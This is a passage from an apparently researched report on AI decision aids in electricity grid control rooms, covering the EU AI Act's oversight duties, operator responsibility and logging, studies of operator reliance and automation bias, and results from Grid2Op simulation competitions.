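The European Union's AI Act regulates both AI systems and the people who use them. Its list of high-risk uses includes AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of the electricity supply, so a decision aid for dispatching falls into this category only if it is a safety component.

The 2024 text defines a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. Recital 55, an introductory paragraph of the Act, is narrower for infrastructure. It refers to systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as a system that monitors water pressure. Software used only for cybersecurity does not count.

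An AI program that blocks any command that would overload a line is probably a safety component, because its purpose is to protect the grid, while a program that forecasts wind output so that a company can buy the next day's power more cheaply probably is not.

A program that recommends remedies for overloads could be a safety component, depending on how it is used. If it only ranks options by cost after conventional software has checked their safety, a failure would mainly waste money. If operators rely on it to find or check a remedy before a line overheats, a failure could damage equipment or start a cascade, and the program is more likely to be a safety component. The definition depends on what the component does and what happens if it fails, so having an operator make the final decision does not determine whether the program qualifies.

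The Act also exempts some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that perform a narrow procedural or preparatory task, if they pose no significant risk. A program that puts an operator's finished switching order into a standard format might qualify. Its supplier would have to document why it qualifies.

For a high-risk system, Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and remain aware of the tendency to trust it too much. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output and to stop the system in a safe state. Article 14 does not require an operator to approve each action, so a machine could take over some tasks. But an operator cannot override a correction that the system conceals, so under joint control the system would at least need to display every change it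 makes. Because the system must stop in a safe state, the designer also has to decide what happens to the grid after somebody presses the stop button.

Article 26 requires the company that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The company must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it presents a serious risk, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If an operator approves every action but has no time to examine any of them, those approvals would be poor evidence of compliance.

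These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported that month. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, including electricity supply, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A European grid company that buys a decision aid now could well still be using it when the duties begin.

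### Does a signature settle responsibility?

A simple rule would make the operator who approves an action responsible for it. Suppose a program recommends sending 100 MW over another route to relieve the two overloaded lines. The screen shows that a line on this route would then carry 560 MW, within its 600 MW rating. The real rating is 500 MW, but somebody entered the wrong number in the database that both the program and the security check use. The operator has one minute to decide, and finding the correct rating in another system would take three. The operator approves the action, and the line overheats.

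The approval proves that the operator authorised the action, not that the operator could have found the error. The operator could have refused, but everything on the screen supported approval, and refusing would have left two lines overloaded. If the company makes the operator responsible for the wrong rating, it also has less reason to correct its database.

Supporters of the simple rule can reply that people in responsible jobs often rely on information they cannot check. Operators already trust the software that estimates the state of the grid, and nobody expects them to repeat its calculations during an alarm. They have training and authority, and they accept responsibility as part of the job. If operators could escape that responsibility by blaming the software, approval would become a formality and perhaps nobody would examine the recommendation.

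This is a good reason to keep a named person responsible for authorising each action. But operators can reasonably rely on the existing software because other people have tested it and answer for its quality. Responsibility for AI advice should be divided in the same way. The operator answers for ignoring a visible warning or skipping a check that there was time to make. The company answers for the data, the procedure and the time it gave the operator, and the supplier answers for defects in the program. In the example, the company bears most of the responsibility.

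To test what was reasonable to expect, investigators could give ten other operators the same screen and the same minute in a simulator, without telling them the outcome. If nine approved the action, the cause would more likely be the system than the individual. If nine noticed a warning and refused, the original operator would have more to explain. The participants would have to believe that the exercise was routine, because people who suspect a trap look harder for problems.

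The simple rule also exposes operators to blame when they reject advice. If an operator refuses a recommendation and customers lose power, the log will include the remedy the machine had offered. An operator who expects blame if a refusal goes badly but sympathy if an approval does has a reason to approve everything. Companies would need to judge refusals, like approvals, by what the operator knew at the time.

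### Records for a later inquiry

Investigators can divide responsibility fairly only if they can reconstruct the decision. The Iberian inquiry struggled to reconstruct even the behaviour of ordinary equipment. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) quotes the panel as explaining that it could not find out why some generators had disconnected because fault recordings were missing. Some data also lacked accurate time stamps, so the exact order of events remained uncertain. When 727 MW and 928 MW disconnect within about a second of each other, a two-second clock error can make the later loss look like the cause of the earlier one.

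AI systems make this harder. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read and done, or why. An inquiry into a hybrid dispatching system would need at least the following records, all timestamped by the same accurate clock.

| Record | What investigators could find out |
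|---|---|
| Grid measurements, their age, and the line ratings in use | Whether the program worked with correct and current data |
| Version of the model and its settings | Which program produced the advice |
| Every recommendation and security check, including rejected options | Whether a better action was available |
| What the screen displayed and for how long | What the operator could have known |
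| Each request for, acceptance of and change in authority | Who had control at each moment |
| The operator's command, the machine's command and the command that reached the equipment | Whether the system changed the operator's decision |
| The operator's reason for an override, and relevant telephone calls | What the operator knew that the program did not |
| The response of the grid | Whether the action worked |

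Recording each command separately matters most in joint control. If the log shows only that the system shifted 350 MW, investigators cannot tell that the operator ordered 100 MW and the machine's command was for 600 MW. The company should also store the original recommendation rather than rely on regenerating it, since a language model can answer the same question differently.

The previous section suggested deleting data on an operator's fatigue at the end of the shift. But if a fatigue score causes a transfer of authority, the company has to keep that score and the measurements behind it so that the operator can challenge the decision. The company could deny managers access to these records and open them only for an inquiry.

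The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), the panel published its factual report on 3 October 2025 and its findings on the causes on 20 March 2026, almost 11 months after the event. A company that kept logs for only six months could have deleted that day's logs in late October, soon after the work on causes began. A grid company should therefore stop all automatic deletion as soon as a serious incident occurs.

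The panel also recommended that grid companies and power producers practise together and be able to deliver standardised data within 24 hours of a major event. A company could test its AI records in the same exercise by asking an engineer from outside the control room to reconstruct a randomly chosen AI recommendation from the logs alone.

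## Do operators decide better with an AI aid?

Nobody has yet shown that operators decide better with an AI aid. Testing this requires comparing how people handle the same grid problems with and without one. Only one published study appears to have done so, and its single participant was a research engineer, not an operator on shift. Chinese-language journals may contain others. Most of the recent studies with operators either test whether they can use an aid or develop ways to measure its effects.

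### Tests with operators in 2025 and 2026

The EU-funded AI4REALNET project develops AI for running electricity grids, railways and air traffic. Its researchers wrote the European framework for joint decision-making described earlier. By September 2025 they had defined 62 performance measures, 12 test scenarios and protocols for measuring workload and trust, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, the project's public progress report. The report contains no results from operators. The test platform connects an operator interface to a simulated grid and to reinforcement-learning agents that give advice (AI4REALNET, 2026). The project runs until the end of March 2027 (AIODP), so results may still come.

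One partner, TenneT, has published a test of its congestion tool, GridOptions. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports results for all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator did 11 small tasks in the control room, such as finding the overloaded lines in a forecast and looking up the switching actions that would relieve them. Four operators completed everything without help, two had a question near the end, and two needed help more often. The average success score was 90 out of 100, and the average score for trust in AI tools was 69.

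Three of the eight then used the tool freely and gave their workload the lowest possible score and the tool's usability about 92 out of 100. The researchers had picked two of the three because those two had done best in the first session, so these ratings are probably too favourable.

The test showed that operators can navigate GridOptions, but not that they relieve congestion better with it, because nobody solved the same problems without it and "success" meant choosing the right steps in the interface. The tool also never offered a poor solution, so the researchers could not tell whether operators would have noticed one. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the results might have been different in a stressful situation.

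German researchers are still working out how to evaluate assistance systems for dispatchers. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026) report in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention* that they know of no standard method. They tested three questionnaires on 96 volunteers, none recruited as professional operators, who did simulated monitoring tasks of varying difficulty. The answers changed with the difficulty, as they should in a useful questionnaire, but the experiment did not test a decision aid. Fraunhofer's *Projektsteckbrief Beautiful* describes a related German project that plans two control-room simulators where grid companies' staff can try out assistance systems.

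The small number of operators makes it very hard to measure whether an aid improves decisions. If an aid cut the share of wrong decisions from 20 to 10 percent, researchers would need about 200 independent decisions with the aid and 200 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the improvement. GridOptions has eight users, and decisions by the same person are not independent. Varying conditions add to the difficulty. Afzal, Prouzeau and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating Cognitive Load in Energy Network Control Rooms*, found that the mental load on Australian operators differed between events, between people in the same session and between parts of one session.

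### One engineer, seven scenarios

The exception is a study at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* by Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022). The participant had a doctorate in power systems and had worked for several utilities. *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations* (2022) is a longer account with the detailed results.

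The engineer worked in a replica control room on a simulated grid with 118 buses. He had to deal with limit violations that the loss of a line or transformer had caused or would cause. In some trials he had only an operations manual and his own experience. In others, a neural-network tool called ACAT also recommended a series of actions, which he was free to ignore. He faced each of the seven scenarios both with and without ACAT, but never the same scenario twice in one day.

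The table compares his first attempt without ACAT to his attempt with it. The middle score measures how much he changed on the grid, and the last measures how far equipment remained outside its limits. Lower is better for both.

| Scenario | Time in seconds, without → with | Size of intervention, without → with | Remaining violations, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage in the north | 591 → 0 | 2 → 1 | 113 → 8 |
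| Easy: high voltage in the west | 462 → 103 | 77 → 296 | 0 → 0 |
| Easy: overloads after losing a line | 417 → 630 | 568 → 491 | 0 → 0 |
| Medium: overload in the south | 468 → 918 | 369 → 182 | 0 → 0 |
| Medium: risk of voltage collapse in the north | 605 → 721 | 448 → 592 | 0 → 0 |
| Medium: voltage collapse in the west | 289 → 148 | 203 → 370 | 46 → 79 |
| Hard: possible blackout | 560 → 746 | 565 → 876 | 1 → 0 |

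With ACAT, the engineer was slower in four scenarios and made larger interventions in four. The zero in the first row means he solved that scenario from memory. Excluding that row, his average time was 544 seconds with ACAT and 467 without it. Chance could easily produce a difference this large (p = 0.69).

Practice had a larger effect than ACAT. When the engineer repeated three scenarios without it, he needed 150 to 194 seconds, compared with 462 to 591 the first time. The most favourable result, the halved intervention for the overload in the south, is therefore hard to interpret. The researchers credit ACAT, but he had already solved that scenario once without it. The overloads after the loss of a line are better evidence, because he used ACAT on his first attempt and still made a smaller intervention. Even there, ACAT may not have caused the improvement, since he often disregarded its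 recommendations.

The western voltage-collapse scenario shows that an operator can find a good plan with the aid and still not carry it out in full. The engineer first tested his solution on a copy of the grid, where it removed every violation. On the simulated "real" grid he left out one step, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the other actions would be enough. The remaining violations were worse than in his attempt without ACAT. He still gave his own performance the highest possible rating, as he did in every scenario. Operators' self-ratings are therefore a poor substitute for calculating the state of the grid after their actions.

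Heart-rate measurements suggested a higher mental load with ACAT in about half of the scenarios, while the engineer's own workload ratings barely changed. The study found no clear benefit or harm from an early prototype. The engineer's reasons for ignoring the advice are more useful than that result.

### When a pair does worse than the program alone

Operators can make better decisions with an AI aid than without one and still do worse than the aid would alone. Whether this happens depends on which advice they accept. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means being able to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

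In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), participants first gave their own answer and then saw the AI's. The researchers looked only at cases where the answers differed:

over-reliance = switches to wrong advice ÷ all initial disagreements with wrong advice

under-reliance = refusals to switch to right advice ÷ all initial disagreements with right advice

Suppose an operator handles 100 alarms, each with one right and one wrong response, and the program recommends the right one 90 times. The operator at first disagrees with 30 of those 90 recommendations, then accepts 24 and still rejects 6, so under-reliance is 6 ÷ 30, or 20 percent. The operator also disagrees at first with 8 of the 10 wrong recommendations but then accepts 6 of them, so over-reliance is 6 ÷ 8, or 75 percent.

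The operator alone would have been right 68 times, and the program alone 90 times. Together they are right 86 times. If the operator had given in to only one wrong recommendation instead of six, the pair would have been right 91 times.

These measures are harder to apply in a control room. An overload often has several workable remedies, so a recommendation can be safe but needlessly expensive. The advice may also appear before the operator has formed an opinion, leaving no initial answer to compare it with. A control group that never sees the advice solves this problem. The count also treats all errors alike, although one wrong switching action could do more damage than the other 13 errors combined.

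### Following wrong advice and ignoring good advice

No published experiment seems to have given grid operators deliberately wrong AI advice. The closest evidence comes from *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), in which Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded 59 percent of the time, while students without it responded to the same events 97 percent of the time. Students with the aid also followed some of its wrong instructions, even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

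In dispatching, an operator might make the first error by approving a rerouting that overloads another line, and the second by overlooking an overload because the aid did not mention it. Requiring the operator's approval for every recommendation helps only with the first error, because the aid makes no recommendation about an overload it misses.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) offers a more distant analogy, from education. Tutors and online participants answered questions about tutoring, and the AI suggested the wrong answer to some of these questions. People who saw a wrong suggestion made significantly more errors on those questions than people who saw none. Expertise reduced the errors but left many of them. When shown the suggestion alone, tutors answered wrongly in 66 percent of these cases and online participants in 76 percent.

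The PNNL engineer had the opposite tendency. ACAT identified equipment by bus number, while operators know substations by name, so he had to translate each recommendation before using it. He said that interpreting the advice took longer than solving the problem without it. ACAT also too often recommended disconnecting customers, and it never proposed switching lines or starting idle power stations. The engineer found remedies in every scenario without disconnecting customers.

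Some of this was good judgement rather than under-reliance, because an operator should reject advice to disconnect customers when a cheaper remedy is available. But poor recommendations can also make an operator ignore later good ones. If the aid has twice proposed cutting load unnecessarily, an operator with ten minutes to relieve an overload has little reason to read its third proposal.

### Losing track of the grid

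To catch a wrong recommendation, an operator has to know what the grid is doing. Researchers call this situation awareness and divide it into three levels: noticing what has changed, understanding what it means, and predicting what will happen next. If one of three parallel lines trips, the operator has to notice the trip, understand that the other two now carry more power, and predict that rising wind generation will overload them.

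PNNL has measured this awareness in operators from four utilities. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes how a trainer interrupted simulated operations to ask questions about all three levels and rated the answers from 1 to 5. The researchers found that awareness did not account for all of the operators' thinking, because operators moved quickly from understanding a problem to planning a response. The study did not compare operators with and without an AI aid.

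For its next courses, PNNL plans to record which displays operators open after an event and compare them with an ideal sequence. Fallon gives two measures:

content accuracy = *TP* / (*TP* + *FP* + *FN*)

order accuracy = *L* / *K*

Here *TP* and *K* are both the number of steps shared by the operator's sequence and the ideal one. *FP* is the number of extra steps the operator took, and *FN* is the number of ideal steps the operator missed. *L* is the length of the longest series of steps that appears in the same order in both sequences.

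Suppose the ideal sequence is alarm list, network diagram, generation, and voltage, and an operator opens the alarm list, generation, network diagram, and weather forecast. Three steps match, one is extra, and one is missing, so content accuracy is 3/5. Two of the three shared steps are in the right order, so order accuracy is 2/3. But a low score does not always mean poor awareness. At TenneT, some operators skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to operate.

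An aid can weaken operators' awareness by turning active work into watching. Six dispatchers interviewed by Rey-Becerra and colleagues described long, quiet periods when work was monotonous and their attention dropped, followed by sudden overload when something failed. In an analogous navigation experiment by Endsley and Kiris (1995), people who had been less aware of the situation took longer to decide after an expert system failed. Awareness suffered less when people had kept more control over the task. These findings favour involving operators in choosing a remedy before the machine reaches its limits.

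### Silent alarms on 14 August 2003

The 2003 North American blackout shows what can happen when operators lose track of the grid without realising it. According to the final report of the US-Canadian task force (2004), the alarm software at FirstEnergy, an Ohio company, stopped working at 14:14. The screens still displayed the grid, but no new alarms appeared. For more than an hour, nobody in the control room knew the software had failed, although the company's computer staff knew of server problems and were trying to fix them.

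The operators received other warnings. At 14:32, a neighbouring company telephoned about a line that had disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had no alarm for it and did not follow up the discrepancy. Between 15:05 and 15:42, three 345 kV lines touched trees and disconnected. They were carrying between 44 and 93 percent of their ratings, so even comparing their loads with their ratings would not have predicted the failures.

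The regional coordinator should have provided a second view of the grid, but an analyst there had switched off the state estimator's automatic runs to fix a problem and forgotten to switch them back on. As a result, two independent safeguards were not working on the same afternoon.

Each lost line pushed more power onto the others. Another 345 kV line disconnected just before 16:06, and the failure then spread far beyond Ohio, leaving about 50 million people without power. The task force concluded that cutting 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron before that line disconnected could have prevented the cascade. Unlike the Spanish operators in 2025, who had little more than a minute, these operators had well over an hour, but they did not know they needed to act.

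An AI aid can fail in the same way as the alarm software, even though that software was not AI. An aid that reads from a frozen alarm list finds nothing wrong and recommends nothing, so operators see the same screen as they would if the grid were healthy. A simple protection is to send a test alarm every minute and display when the last one arrived. If the test alarm is missing, the screen should display "no data" instead of an empty list of recommendations. Operators also need to check whether the screen is right when a telephone call contradicts it.

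### Losing skill through disuse

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation can make the operator's remaining work harder. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, including taking over when the automation fails. Those moments are the most difficult and require more skill than usual, but operators' skills fade because automation has taken away the everyday work in which they used to practise. Operators therefore need more training when the automation is reliable.

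In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven, Recker and Schooler had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' ability to read the instruments and control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even when they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument.

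If the analogy holds, an operator who has used an aid for years would still remember how to issue a switching instruction but might struggle to work out where the power will flow afterwards. Nobody seems to have made a comparable measurement of operators who use AI aids. A grid company could start by testing its operators on scenarios without an aid before it installs one, then repeating the test every year. Without the first test, the company could not tell later whether their skills had declined.

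### Explanations, confidence scores and several options

The tutoring experiment tested whether explanations help people judge an AI's advice by adding highlighted passages, written reasoning or both to its suggestions. On questions where the AI was wrong, people in every group given an explanation still made more errors than people who had seen no suggestion.

Explanations may do more to reduce under-reliance, if the advice is good. On average, the PNNL engineer rated the statement that he understood how ACAT would help with his decisions only 1.86 out of 5. But Wenskovitch and colleagues warn that greater transparency may not be enough to build trust, and say developers should also improve the system's performance.

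A confidence score can help operators decide which recommendations to check more closely, but only if it is calibrated. This means, for example, that about 70 percent of the recommendations scored at 70 percent turn out to be right. Calibration is hard to establish for rare faults because engineers have few cases to count.

Even a good confidence score may not improve decisions. In an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), people used an AI's predictions to guess strangers' incomes. The scores brought their trust closer to the AI's reliability, but the joint decisions did not become more accurate. The researchers suggest that the outcome may depend on whether people have enough knowledge that the AI lacks. Operators sometimes have such knowledge, for example after a call from a maintenance crew, so the scores might improve decisions in a control room.

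GridOptions instead offers several strategies, with evidence for and against each. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* claims that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. The claim is plausible because the operator has to compare the options and cannot simply click "accept". But TenneT's test included no poor options, so it could not check the claim. Offering several options also does not protect against an error they all share, such as a wrong line rating in the database.

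Comparing options takes time, too. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) proposes different designs for different deadlines, following two sessions in which TenneT operators thought aloud as they worked. For the next day, when forecasts still diverge, the operator and the AI would explore groups of plans for different weather. Within the day, they would prepare a sequence of plans to use as conditions change. In real time, the operator would restrict the search to one region and a few minutes, and the AI would help find a single plan. The researchers have not yet measured whether these designs lead to better decisions.

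### Trust is not the same as correct use

Many of these studies measure trust with questionnaires, which record operators' attitudes to an aid rather than how much they rely on it. In five of the seven PNNL scenarios, the engineer's average trust in ACAT was between 1.7 and 2.3 out of 5, about one point below his trust in the written procedures. In two of those five, his intervention was much smaller with ACAT than without it. The trust ratings therefore did not indicate in which scenarios ACAT might have helped.

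A high score is just as ambiguous. TenneT's 69 out of 100 could be too low or too high, depending on how good the tool is. To interpret it, researchers also need to know how often the tool is right and what operators do when it is wrong.

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study from emergency medicine, separates these questions. Each participant worked through 12 cases: three with no AI support, three with an AI summary of the information, and six with the summary plus two recommendations each. The researchers made three of these 12 recommendations deliberately wrong and placed the errors in borderline decisions to make them believable.

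A similar test for dispatching could show whether operators benefit from the recommendation or only from a better display of the grid. If the display alone helps as much, a grid company could get the benefit without the risk that operators follow wrong advice.

### Can training and better interfaces solve this?

These problems may be due to bad design and inexperience, and the PNNL study partly supports that explanation. Developers can easily replace bus numbers with substation names and make the program cut load only as a last resort. The engineer had only one day of training and said he had not seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability. A better tool and a few weeks of practice might have produced a very different result.

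Training can also teach operators to recognise where a model tends to fail. PNNL has developed a course that does this by having operators study examples the model classified correctly and incorrectly. Regular practice without the aid would help operators keep their skills.

These measures will probably work better against under-reliance than against over-reliance. A confusing display annoys operators every day, so they complain and somebody fixes it, but wrong advice that looks right causes no complaint until it does harm. In the flight experiment, students followed the aid even when it contradicted their training. As the program improves, its errors become rarer, so operators get less practice at catching them and more reason to expect the next recommendation to be correct.

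Simulator sessions with deliberately wrong advice could supply the missing practice, but if a quarter of the recommendations are wrong, as in the medical study, operators will be suspicious. On shift, where perhaps one in a thousand is wrong, they may stop checking them. The training would have to include long runs of good advice before an unexpected error, which takes a lot of simulator time.

Fallon's presentation reports no measured effect of the AI course. PNNL could test the course by giving trained and untrained operators the same wrong recommendation some months after the training, in an exercise the operators believe is about something else. If the trained operators catch the error much more often without rejecting more good advice, the defenders would have evidence for their reply. Until then, a grid company has better reason to rely on a power-flow calculation that rejects a dangerous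 action than on an operator's ability to spot it.

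## What has testing on simulated grids shown?

On a small simulated grid, the best learned programs can now run the network for weeks with almost no failures. On a larger grid in a 2021 competition, the two best programs failed in a third of the test weeks, often without useful warning. Simulated tests produce far more data than trials with operators, because a program can work through years of operation without tiring an operator. However, they test a program only on problems that the simulator contains.

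### Grid2Op and its competitions

Much of this research uses Grid2Op, an open-source simulator from the French grid company RTE. The simulation advances in steps, usually of five minutes. At each step, the agent receives the flow on every line, the power produced and consumed at each point, the network layout and a list of lines out of service. It can try an action on a copy of the current grid before choosing one. It may switch a line, regroup the connections in a substation, change generation or do nothing. Grid2Op then calculates the power flows and moves to the next step, with new demand and wind and solar output.

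Several rules imitate the limits of real equipment. According to *RL2Grid* (2025), a standard set of tests built on the simulator, Grid2Op limits how fast generators can change their output and how often an agent can act on the same line. In the 2021 competition, an agent could rearrange only one substation per step, and a line disconnected if it stayed overloaded for too long, for example 15 minutes. In the earlier three-line example, an agent would therefore have about three steps to bring the two overloaded lines back to 500 MW. A run ends early, as "game over", if any consumer loses supply.

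RTE started the "Learning to Run a Power Network" competitions to attract machine-learning researchers to the problem. The first ran for six weeks in 2019 and ended with ten secret test scenarios, according to *Learning to run a power network challenge for training topology controllers* (2019). Its score rewarded spare capacity on the lines. Later editions scored operating cost, and a 2023 edition also counted carbon emissions, according to Artelys' *Artificial agents designed to run a power network* (2024).

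| Year | Theme | Winning approach |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Switching on a 14-bus grid | Reinforcement learning that began by imitating examples |
| 2020 | Coping with the sudden loss of lines | Search through a fixed set of actions, guided by a trained network |
| 2021 | Warning the operator | Fast predictions, then a search up to four actions ahead |
| 2022 | Adaptability | The AlphaZero agent described earlier |
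| 2023 | Remake of the 2022 edition, at Delft | Reinforcement learning with hand-written rules |

*Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* reports that a team with no background in power systems produced a satisfactory agent in the 2020 edition, which showed that Grid2Op had made the problem accessible. But learning alone has seldom been enough. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, note that programs built from expert rules and brute-force search, with no reinforcement learning, took several top-three places. A hand-written rule from 2019, which makes the agent do nothing unless a line is close to its limit, also became standard in later entries.

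### Calling for help in time

The 2021 edition came closest to hybrid dispatching, because an agent could raise an alarm when it predicted it would fail. RTE did not expect operators to hand over control. Marot (2022), an RTE researcher, described the competition agents as "still far from" near-perfect and said nobody would deploy them autonomously.

*Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results of a competition that about 100 participants entered. The final test had 24 week-long scenarios on roughly a third of a standard 118-bus grid. A simulated opponent disconnected a line about once a day. Alarms counted for 30 percent of the score, and operating cost counted for 70 percent.

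An alarm counted only if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the failure, with 35 minutes as the ideal. The agent also had to name one of three areas where the trouble would start. A week without failure earned 100 points for alarms, and a failure without a valid alarm cost 200. For a failure with a valid alarm, the score was:

alarm score = 100 × [1 − ((35 − *t*) ÷ 25)²] × *F*

Here *t* is the warning time in minutes, and *F* is 1 for the right area and about 0.67 for the wrong one. A warning 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong area would earn about 43 points. (The published formula lacks the square, but the published scores fit only if it is there.)

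To discourage constant alarms, the organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget of at most three units. Each alarm used one unit, and the budget recovered by 1.5 units a day.

The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks. In the eight weeks each agent failed, the winner gave a valid alarm five times and the runner-up four times. In six of the seven other failures, the agent's best attempt came too late, just ten minutes before the end and often after the opponent had disconnected an important high-voltage line. In the seventh, it came too early, 75 minutes before the end.

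The alarms were also poor at locating the problem. Judging by their scores, only one of the nine valid alarms named the right area, while random guesses would have been right about three times. An operator who followed the other eight would have studied the wrong part of the grid first.

False alarms were common too. The winner kept the grid running for about 132 simulated days in total and raised about 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 alarms for eight failures. Some of the alarms without a failure may have been reasonable, because the danger was real and the agent then found a remedy. But an operator would soon have learned that a blackout rarely followed an alarm.

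Marot and colleagues also tested simple alarm rules on two other agents, over 24 scenarios, each a month long, that neither agent completed. One agent never acted, and the other searched for remedies by simulation. The first rule raised an alarm when a line was out and another was overloaded. It correctly warned of 14 failures by the passive agent but only 10 by the active one. Another rule, which also simulated the loss of further lines, raised these numbers to 21 and 13.

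The passive agent's failures were easier to predict because an overload that nobody corrects usually gets worse. The active agent fixed many overloads, so an overload alone was a poor predictor of failure. A grid company that installs a more capable agent therefore cannot assume that the old alarm rule still works, and has to test the agent and the alarm together.

No person received these alarms. The competition measured whether an agent could warn an operator 35 minutes ahead, but not whether an operator could then keep the grid running.

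### The 36-bus and 62-bus experiments

Wang and colleagues also trained their 36-bus agents in Grid2Op. The grid had 59 lines, and the training data covered 576 scenarios of 28 days each, in five-minute steps. Random lines failed at random times every day. Four agents each controlled some of the possible actions, saw the whole grid and shared what they learned. Their shortlist of 1,500 actions came from a tree search, which explores the consequences of one action after another.

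The researchers tested the agents on 24 weeks of scenarios that were not in the training data. They report no survival time or comparison with another program, nor, as noted earlier, a failure rate. They also do not define the "extreme" scenarios in which the agents did less well. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the agents would have beaten the 2021 winner, which got through two thirds of its weeks.

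The agents took a reported 35 milliseconds per decision, about 0.01% of the five minutes available for each step. This speed is useful mainly because it leaves time to check the decision, either with a power-flow calculation or by showing it to an operator.

In the 62-bus experiment described earlier, the simulated grid collapsed when the program worked alone but stayed stable when the program and a dispatcher worked together. Human knowledge entered through the training data, the check against experience and the dispatcher's actions.

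The region is part of a 300-bus model, and the test lasted about 18 steps, or 90 minutes. The overloads were small, and the published graph of the highest line loading covers only 97 to 103 percent of the rating.

The two runs had already diverged by the second overload, because the dispatcher's earlier shift of generation had improved the loading of the lines. The program then faced a different and possibly easier problem than the one it had failed to solve alone, so its better result does not establish that working with a person improved its performance.

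Two further runs would help separate the causes. In one, both versions would start from the same grid state just before the second overload. In the other, the program would try its next-best action whenever a proposal failed a check, with no dispatcher to take over. If that version also kept the grid stable, the stability would be due to the checks rather than the dispatcher. Wang and colleagues do not say who the dispatcher was, so it is unclear how skilled a dispatcher must be to achieve this result.

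### Building in operators' knowledge

A program can also learn from operators' knowledge during training, so it does not have to discover everything by trial and error. In imitation learning, the program copies an expert's decisions. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used this method to adjust generation every five minutes on a modified 118-node grid (*Real-time power system dispatch scheme using grid expert strategy-based imitation learning*).

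The program first learned from stored examples of the expert's decisions. A program trained only this way can make a small mistake, reach a grid state that no example covers, and then make a larger mistake. So in the second stage, the program acted in the simulator while the expert supplied the right decision for each new state it reached.

The "expert" was a set of written rules, not a person. The rules identify generators on either side of an overloaded line and adjust their output to relieve it. The researchers report that computation was about 17 times more efficient and training 14.5 times faster in comparisons with a traditional dispatch method and a reinforcement-learning agent. Faster training makes it practical to update the program when the network changes. But a program that copies written rules has the same gaps they do, including any knowledge that nobody managed to put into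 words.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligent Emergency Generator Rejection Schemes Based on Knowledge Fusion*, used an expert rule to narrow the search instead. After a severe fault, some generators can speed up and fall out of step with the rest of the grid. Quickly disconnecting some of them can restore stability. In China, experts normally choose in advance which generators to disconnect for each expected fault, by trying options in a simulator until one works. An automatic system then looks up their choice when a fault occurs.

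The researchers trained an agent to do the experts' part of this work on a standard 39-bus grid with ten generating stations. They simulated 1,782 faults, of which 170 made a particular group of four stations unstable. The agent trained on 130 of these and was tested on the other 40. The expert rule restricted it to stations whose generators had fallen out of step. A third version also learned from good solutions the researchers had found by exhaustive search.

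| Training method | Attempts needed for 40 faults | Faults solved |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 73.1 | 38.6 |
| With the expert rule | 54.0 | 39.5 |
| With the rule and good examples | 51.0 | 39.8 |

The numbers are averages over repeated runs, and the fewest possible attempts would be 40. The rule cut the number of attempts by about a quarter. It had little room to improve the share of faults solved, which was already above 96 percent, and it did not lead the agent to disconnect less generation. The total reward, which falls as the agent disconnects more, was 354 without the rule and 351 with it, well within the variation between runs. Only the good examples improved the reward, raising it to 373.

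This is a promising use of AI for a grid company because engineers can check every entry in the table beforehand and reject the bad ones, so nobody has to trust the agent during an emergency. The test does not show how the agent would handle a different grid or a fault unlike the 1,782 in the study.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Zetto and colleagues report the strongest recent result with full figures. They compared several agents on the 14-bus grid from the first competition, measuring how long each kept the grid running. Each scenario lasted 8,064 steps, or 28 days.

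| Agent | Average share of the 28 days survived |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 10.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, shifts generation | 20.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, switches the layout | 40.3% |
| The same, with staged training | 51.2% |
| Best earlier type of agent, with added rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style agent | 92.8% |
| AlphaZero-style agent with a simpler reward | 98.4% |

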